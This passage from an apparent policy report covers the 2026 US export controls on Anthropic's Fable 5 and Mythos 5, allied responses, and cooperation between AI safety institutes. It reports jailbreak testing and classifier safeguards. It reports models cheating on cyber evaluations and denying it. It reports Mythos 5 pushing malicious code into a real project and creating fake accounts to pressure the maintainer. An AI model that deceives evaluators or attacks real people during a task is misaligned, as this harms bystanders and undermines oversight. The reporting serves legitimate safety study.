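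On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

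On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

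The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions, partly because defenders use such models to find and repair flaws.

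On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. According to Chatham House, all these partners were American. On the same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request rather than under a licence requirement, and told the government who they were.

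Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June. He told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or release them to foreigners in the United States, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

| Date | Decision | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
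| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners for Mythos 5 | None | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | General public worldwide, from 1 July | Approved US organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

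Commerce acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic lists four, some of which continue work it was already doing:

- early access for designated US agencies to major new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
- quick notice to the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
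- staff and computing power for joint research with the government
- work towards a voluntary standard on security and evaluation for all frontier developers

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. UK AISI had worked on the original safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't name any foreign institute that tested the revised ones. No allied government is known to have had a say in imposing or lifting the controls, and none received an exemption.

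### Why lawyers called the order new

The first letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a separate regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

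According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have covered only model weights, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Foreign customers of Fable 5 never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet and get answers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

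The order's geographical scope was also new. The military intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the British and Japanese.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most promising argument the department could make concerns *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Access would then give away some of the technology. But under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, isn't an export, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The essay doubts that the possibility of distillation should carry more weight than the possibility of recovering source code.

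Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left open whether it had the authority to impose them. When BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in November, it took the more conventional approach of requiring a licence for the hardware.

The legal theory could affect foreign users even if the department never repeats the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Companies that adopted such checks would spread a security condition through their sign-up pages without any agreement between governments.

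### How the partners reacted

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, presented access as a defence issue, since armed forces use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity.

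Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an exchange in the House of Lords on 16 June, when members questioned the government. A minister said that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to test both models before release, and that the government was in touch with Washington. One peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that might reveal instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or prevent such a launch. The minister did not address the claim about what the testing had found, and said that existing regulators in each sector were best placed to manage the risks.

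A month later, on 16 July, the government promoted Britain's "sovereign capability" and a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Hansard. The suspension had given ministers another reason to invest in British technology but had not persuaded them to legislate on frontier safety.

Japan reacted more calmly. On 16 June its Financial Services Agency said that a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue", because Japan had begun preparing early to test its financial systems. The order named only the two new models, so Japanese access to Mythos Preview should have continued. The agency was more concerned about the release itself, and said Japan had already told the United States it was worried about making Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available globally, even for three days. On 19 June the Japanese government published a draft revision of its national AI plan, six months after the original. Tech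 Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the draft names Claude Mythos as a catalyst. Japanese officials had been worried about the model's abilities since April, so those worries explain the revision at least as well as the American order does.

India wanted a promise of reliable supply. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in its technology ministry, brought up the risk of an American "kill switch" at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June, while the suspension was still in force. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying US officials had assured India that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". In The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*, Jacob Helberg is less definite, describing a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models to trusted partners. The assurance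 Krishnan reported also did little for India's immediate problem, which was that it had not yet received access.

India therefore began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control, Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. By July its cybersecurity agency was examining important software with other models, which Krishnan said had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability, according to Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). The ministry was still negotiating for access to Mythos. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that Krishnan also told reporters at the summit that AI needed innovation and that it was too early to regulate it.

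No Gulf government is known to have protested publicly. The UAE and Qatar joined the AI Opportunity statement at the summit, and the UAE was about two weeks from receiving its new chip exemption, so it had good reason to avoid a dispute.

Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". When The National asked how this fitted with the order against Anthropic, a State Department representative answered that the United States could promote its technology and protect it at the same time (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Helberg did not respond to questions about Anthropic, but said that a careful release of advanced models would keep friends and partners from being attacked. This was a safety argument of a kind, although the US government had decided alone which threats its partners needed protection from.

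Leaders outside the six partners were also worried. At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider. Some governments tried to negotiate a scheme to give trusted countries access to the most capable models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that European leaders who met Trump and the AI companies at the summit did not discuss the order and that the meeting was inconclusive.

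### Safeguards that travel with the model

The developer usually affects foreign users more directly than the US government does. When the classifiers for Anthropic's Fable 5 block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would have to get past a wide safety margin before it unlocked anything dangerous. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help investigate attacks.

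This is regulation by code, in Lawrence Lessig's sense. It needs no decision by the user's government and can work much faster than law. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and put it between the model and every user in the world, which no treaty could have done. Anthropic has also revised the rules for biology on its own initiative. According to its account of the work, it launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier, then consulted experts and rewrote the "constitution" that sets out which requests the system should allow.

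Allied governments can influence these rules through testing. UK AISI and CAISI both tested early versions of the classifiers for previous models and found vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says helped it strengthen the classifiers. A weakness that a British official finds can therefore improve protection for users in India or Qatar. The developer still decides how to respond, and the Lords exchange suggests that British politicians do not always know what it decided.

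Company rules can also serve both safety and commercial purposes. In June, Anthropic secretly gave weaker answers to some Fable users who asked for help developing large language models. After critics objected, it made the restriction visible. Anthropic cited national security, but its terms of service also forbid customers from using the model to build competing systems (Fortune, 2026). A middle power that wanted to develop its own models would have reason to see the restriction as protection for an American business. Users who find the rules too strict can switch to an open model with fewer safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to RUSI.

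After the suspension, Anthropic started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. The technique in the Amazon report would probably have scored low on at least the first criterion, since older models could do the same work. A shared scale might have prevented the June shutdown. Foreign governments could also adopt the scale, although American companies would have written it.

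Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Foreign customers could benefit, because an auditor who finds a weak control in California may improve a service that people also use in London and Abu Dhabi. But the commitments are voluntary, the deadlines have not yet passed, and none of these steps lets an allied government help choose the auditors or see their results.

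### A safety standard or an American decision?

There is a reasonable case that the US government enforced a safety standard worldwide in June. It learned that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, the developer withdrew the model, a government institute tested the repair, and the model became available again. A drug regulator might handle a contaminated medicine similarly. This is the closest the partnerships have come so far to a safety norm that changes what a developer does and not just what it says. Japanese concern about the original release also suggests that at least one ally would have welcomed more caution.

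The details fit this reading less well. The order restricted users by nationality rather than by what they were trying to do. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while British government testers could not. The older models that produced the same exploit stayed on sale. The department never published a threshold that other developers could meet or other governments could copy. The American executive order of 2 June uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see first, so partner governments can hardly adopt the same rule. RUSI contrasts the executive order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when officials may demand information and carry out evaluations.

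The administration's motives are harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a disagreement over military contracts, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had provoked it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

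Allies may have concluded that the United States alone decides when a model is safe enough for them. Brookings argues that the embargo "brands allies as adversaries" and undermines both Pax Silica and the administration's plans to export American AI. Events in September gave this view some support. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic did not give UK AISI the model to test before release, although similar American organisations received it. The EU's cybersecurity agency had no access either. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute calls any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026)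 shows that the institute tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

The second reading explains more of what happened, but the allies' public responses were mostly about access to the models. Britain asked for an exemption, India for a guarantee and the G7 countries for a list of trusted customers. None of them is known to have asked for a say in which abilities are too dangerous to release, though Japan came closest by objecting to the launch. If a scheme for trusted partners emerges, it could give these governments dependable access while still leaving decisions about dangerous abilities entirely to the US government and the developers.

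Excluding allies also harms safety. Chatham House points out that a ban on foreign access extends to foreign safety institutes, and argues that it weakens the shared evidence and trust governments would need in an emergency caused by AI. The June order cut off British testers' access to two of the world's most capable models, which they had just finished testing for weaknesses.

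## Cooperation between national AI safety institutes

The American order of June 2026 interrupted one of the longest-running relationships between national AI safety institutes. Supporters of such relationships hope that engineers will keep working together even while their governments quarrel over trade. Others worry that because institutes can only work on what their governments allow, a narrower American mandate will eventually narrow the mandates of the other institutes. The institutes publish enough about their work for outsiders to check both predictions.

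### A network of ten members

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, names the same ten.

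Of the six partners, only the UK and Japan belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, the main forum where governments compare tests of AI models. A government does not need a safety institute to take part. The EU sends its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act, and Australia joined as a founding member a year before it announced an institute. India has an institute but is not a member, even though the network planned discussions at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the three partners over which chip licences gave Washington the most leverage, are also not members.

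The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. British ministers presented the network's new name as a way to build trust in AI and so encourage people to use it.

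The United States stayed in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and two months later its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there, as well as for rigorous measurement.

### What the institutes exchange

The institutes mostly share methods. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members broadly agreed on, along with questions they had not settled. It finished its first full guidance document by the time of the Seoul meeting, for "third-party evaluators" (testers who do not work for the model's developer).

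If British and Japanese testers both want to know whether a model can break into a company's server, the guidance asks them first to define what they want to learn and choose a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that fits. They then need the same settings, such as how long the model may work on each task, and the same scoring rules. They also have to work on *elicitation*, which means improving the prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can. A model that fails with clumsy tools might succeed with better ones, and an attacker would look for the better ones. Testers should also keep detailed logs, because a program crash can be mistaken for the model's inability to do the task.

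The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the guidance builds "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, a CAISI document about automated benchmark tests. NIST had already said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Because both sides describe the connection, this is among the best evidence that an American text has shaped partner institutes' work. It came after both prosperity deals.

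The guidance only partly meets the test for transmission, though. The network is older than the deals and includes countries that never signed one, so its members might well have written similar guidance without the deals. Like the prosperity deals, the guidance doesn't specify which abilities are dangerous or what a developer should do about them. A companion essay by France's institute comes closer to addressing these questions. It advises testers with limited resources to first identify the decision their results will inform and what result would change it.

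The institutes also share software. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the code behind its tests in an Engineering Playbook. An institute in Tokyo or Nairobi can therefore use the same program to run the same test. Staff exchanges are harder to trace from published work, although the 2024 UK-US agreement and the Technology Prosperity Deal both provide for them.

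Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods but hold back sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical and biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. Publishing these details could help criminals and could spoil the test, since developers might train a model on the questions. Institutes that want to compare their most sensitive tests therefore have to trust each other with secrets, which is much easier for two governments that already share intelligence than for a network of ten.

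### The network's joint tests

The network has run three joint tests, largely to find out whether different institutes can get the same results when they test the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a small pilot before the San Francisco meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept". The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text.

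Small differences in method changed the scores, and so did technical changes that make a model cheaper to run. For example, a company that hosts a model may compress it, and the compressed copy can give different answers. Two institutes could therefore believe they had tested the same model when they had tested slightly different versions.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The testers gave two open models more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They tried to get help with violent and non-violent crimes, to extract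 private information or protected works, and to jailbreak the models.

The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. An AI judge and human reviewers did not always agree on whether an answer was safe, so the participants called for clearer instructions to reviewers and more careful testing of AI judges. They also found that translating a request literally was often not enough, because the request has to make sense in the culture it supposedly comes from.

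In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

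The agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of cases in English, and slightly less often in other languages overall, according to the AI Security Institute. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with best results of about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise with conversational models. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models, data and topics, but it suggests that a model that refuses a dangerous question may still do something harmful when given a task and access to an email account.

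Testers sometimes disagreed because they understood the task differently. If an agent sends a customer's telephone number to a colleague, one tester may see a leak and another ordinary office work. Singapore and South Korea then ran a smaller test to study leaks that occur in routine use, without an attacker, because an agent may fail to understand that information is sensitive (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* says that most earlier research had looked at agents under attack.

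The United States helped to lead the pilot but does not appear in the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises. However, Singapore's institute says it ran the third with nine other members, which would be the whole network, including the United States. The Trump administration had been in office for only three weeks when the second exercise was published, so it cannot be the only reason for the US absence from that exercise. The other members tested privacy, fraud and languages in these two rounds, apparently without much American help.

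### The British and American institutes

The British and American institutes have worked together more closely than any other pair. In April 2024 they agreed to carry out at least one joint test. By the end of that year they had tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and the ability to write software, including software for AI research.

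Both institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became CAISI in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but FedScoop observed that the institute's main role seemed largely unchanged. It would still test models and act as the government's contact with industry.

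The American mandate did change in one respect. The centre now has a duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (CAISI took this longer name in the autumn of 2026.) It is also supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards. The centre might therefore oppose a British official who wanted to turn the results of a joint test into a legal requirement.

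The US and UK institutes continued their testing, and the Technology Prosperity Deal between their governments added little to what they were already doing. In September 2025, a few days before the governments signed it, OpenAI described both institutes' work on its products. CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI had looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic published a similar account of the institutes' work on its classifiers.

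For the same reason, they lost little when Washington suspended the deal in December 2025. They contributed to the network's list of practices in February 2026, and both governments tested the safeguards of Fable 5 before its release in June. On 23 July they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack.

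The institutes have also studied the same subjects separately. In 2026 CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and UK AISI measured how far both models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks. Both institutes have published research on models that cheat in evaluations, for instance by finding a solution online instead of doing the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated in British tests on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

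The technical work continued despite the suspension of the trade deal, probably because it never depended on the deal. It relied on an older agreement between the institutes and on voluntary access from developers, and the voluntary access turned out to be the weak point.

### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in early September. According to ITPro, it was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release, though the British government said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

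The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and justified the policy by saying "they're American companies". By then the companies had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, calls the episode the institute's second blow in a month.

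The American argument has some merit, because if a model can find flaws in government computers, the government will want to repair them before anyone else, even a close ally, sees the model. But British testers don't need to wait until the Americans have finished. Both institutes had examined o1 and Fable 5 before release. A second team with different methods may find a weakness that the first one missed, but the finding can delay the launch only if it arrives before release.

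On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its short-lived restriction. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softening of the American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier the president's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. UK AISI later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, so access had resumed in practice.

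The British institute has no legal right to see American models. The White House kept one from it through an informal request, without using any legal power, and an informal decision later reversed that request. The Technology Prosperity Deal would not have prevented this even if it had been in force, because its clause on the institutes does not promise either side access to unreleased models.

### Changes at the American centre

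The American centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage the centre.

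That arrangement matters for the allies because British testers who work with their American counterparts now deal more directly with the White House. Cairncross's office made the request to withhold models from the British, and Kratsios opposes global AI governance.

In early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The centre published again later that month. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, requests comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without one. NIST has also announced practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and testing.

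A central question in AI safety is uplift, or how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. A model may know a great deal of biology and still add little to what a novice could find in a library, or it may make an incompetent attacker dangerous. Researchers can measure uplift by giving similar people the same task, letting only some of them use the model, and comparing the results. These trials are slow and expensive, so a shared method would be particularly useful to smaller institutes. However, guidance on method does not replace published tests of particular models, and if the United States has stopped publishing those, other governments will know less about what it has found.

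### What UK AISI has found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has become the main government source of public evidence about frontier models. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report.

The UK AI Security Institute's inaugural report said that the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system tested, but the safeguards were improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase.

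Attack capabilities have grown faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far better than even the shorter estimate predicted. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations.

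In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

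The AI Security Institute published a report on the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. The institute resumed most of its work around the start of October. For part of September, it lacked sufficient access to new American models and could not run its riskiest cyber tests on the models it had.

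Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its reasons for thinking so were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

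A British team discovered dangerous behaviour in an American model, published an account of its own mistakes and then investigated the cause. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. The incident is a good example of what a foreign institute can add, and other institutes can learn from it whatever their governments think of global governance.

In October the AI Security Institute set out the practices it thinks companies need most urgently as risks begin to appear during model development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) names the renamed American centre as a partner. Publication does not give the institute authority over developers, and the paper says that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute hopes its recommendations will later inform technical standards.

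### Japan's institute

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI safety and to *red teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In 2024 it also worked with NIST on a crosswalk that matches Japan's guidelines for AI businesses with the American risk management framework, so that a company following one can find the corresponding parts of the other.

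The crosswalk is a practical result of cooperation with the United States, but it predates the Technology Prosperity Deal by more than a year. Japan's leading role in the joint tests of February and July 2025 also came before the deal. The exchange was therefore already working when the deal promised to "refocus" the partnership on innovation and industry standards. No joint Japanese-American test of a frontier model is publicly known from the year since the deal.

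Japan seems to follow the example of the British AI safety institute at least as much as that of the American one. Japan's institute had about 30 staff at the end of 2025, when the national AI plan called for doubling that number quickly and eventually building an institute on the scale of the British one, which has about 200. This looks like the imitation between organizations that DiMaggio and Powell described. If the new staff test models as well as writing guides, the British example will have influenced both the institute's size and the work it does.

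### India's institute

India's institute, announced in January 2025, coordinates work at universities and other research bodies instead of running one large central laboratory. Its projects deal with subjects such as deepfakes, biased algorithms and privacy. In a country with 22 official languages and huge elections with heavy online campaigning, these are more immediate concerns than whether a model could help someone design a pathogen.

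When India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it set aside about 20 crore rupees (roughly $2.4 million) for "safe and trusted AI". This was about 0.2 per cent of the programme's total budget of more than 10,000 crore rupees. Most of the rest was for computing power, start-ups and applications.

India's institute is not known to have tested a frontier model before release or to have run a joint test with CAISI. Neither the TRUST initiative of February 2025 nor India's signing of the Pax Silica Declaration a year later changed that. India's response to Mythos Preview came mainly from its technology ministry and cybersecurity agency, and the safety institute had little visible part in it.

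### Has the American mandate narrowed everyone's work?

The main joint tests show how the American contribution has changed.

| Date | Participants | What they tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | An open model's knowledge, accuracy and languages |
| November–December 2024 | US, UK | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release: biology, cyberattacks, software |
| February 2025 | Nine network members, without the US | Safeguards of two open models in ten languages |
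| July 2025 | Nine network members, without the US in the published list | Agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity |
| 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Agents: data leaks in routine work |
| July 2026 | US, UK | Kimi K3: cyberattacks |

The two institutes published joint findings on unreleased American models in 2024, while their joint publication in 2026 covered a Chinese model and a single risk. This fits the American centre's current mandate to assess the systems of "adversaries" and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Both governments still test American models before release, but developers now describe much of that work in their own announcements, so outsiders learn what the companies choose to include.

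The narrower mandate has not had the same effect on the other institutes, which have kept a good deal of freedom over what they study and how. UK AISI dropped bias as a subject in 2025, but has since studied how AI systems persuade people, whether they identify themselves as AI when asked, and whether humans will be able to oversee them. The rest of the network ran tests on fraud and privacy without needing American approval. UK AISI also signed a cooperation agreement with Australia's new institute in May 2026 and took part in a joint statement with Germany in June.

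The British have much less freedom over which models they can test. Anyone can download an open model, however, so they could keep testing those if Washington again closed access to new American models. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testers with only open models could therefore still learn roughly what a frontier model could do, but usually several months after its release.

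## Military AI partnerships and rules for responsible use

Civilian safety institutes leave most military systems to defence ministries, which have their own partnerships and rules. In 2023 the United States tried to spread a safety norm for military AI by drawing up rules and asking other governments to endorse them. The UK and Japan did so. Since 2025 the United States has opposed or declined to sign several similar texts.

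### The American declaration of 2023

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists ten non-binding measures. By the time implementation began that November, 45 other states had endorsed it. The number had reached 58 a year later.

Most of the measures concern how armed forces develop and manage AI. Military lawyers should review weapons that use AI, and senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. Operators need enough training to notice when a system is wrong instead of trusting it by habit. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its developers should test it for those uses throughout its life. Armed forces should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

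A state can follow all ten measures without having a person approve each attack. The declaration requires accountability within "a responsible human chain of command and control". A commander could arguably meet this requirement by setting limits in advance and letting a weapon choose targets within them.

The measures on defined uses, testing and switching off closely follow the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in February 2020. The governments that endorsed the declaration therefore accepted a version of American military policy as an international standard. This is stronger textual evidence of American influence on safety than anything in the technology deals, but the declaration predates all of them.

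### The REAIM summits

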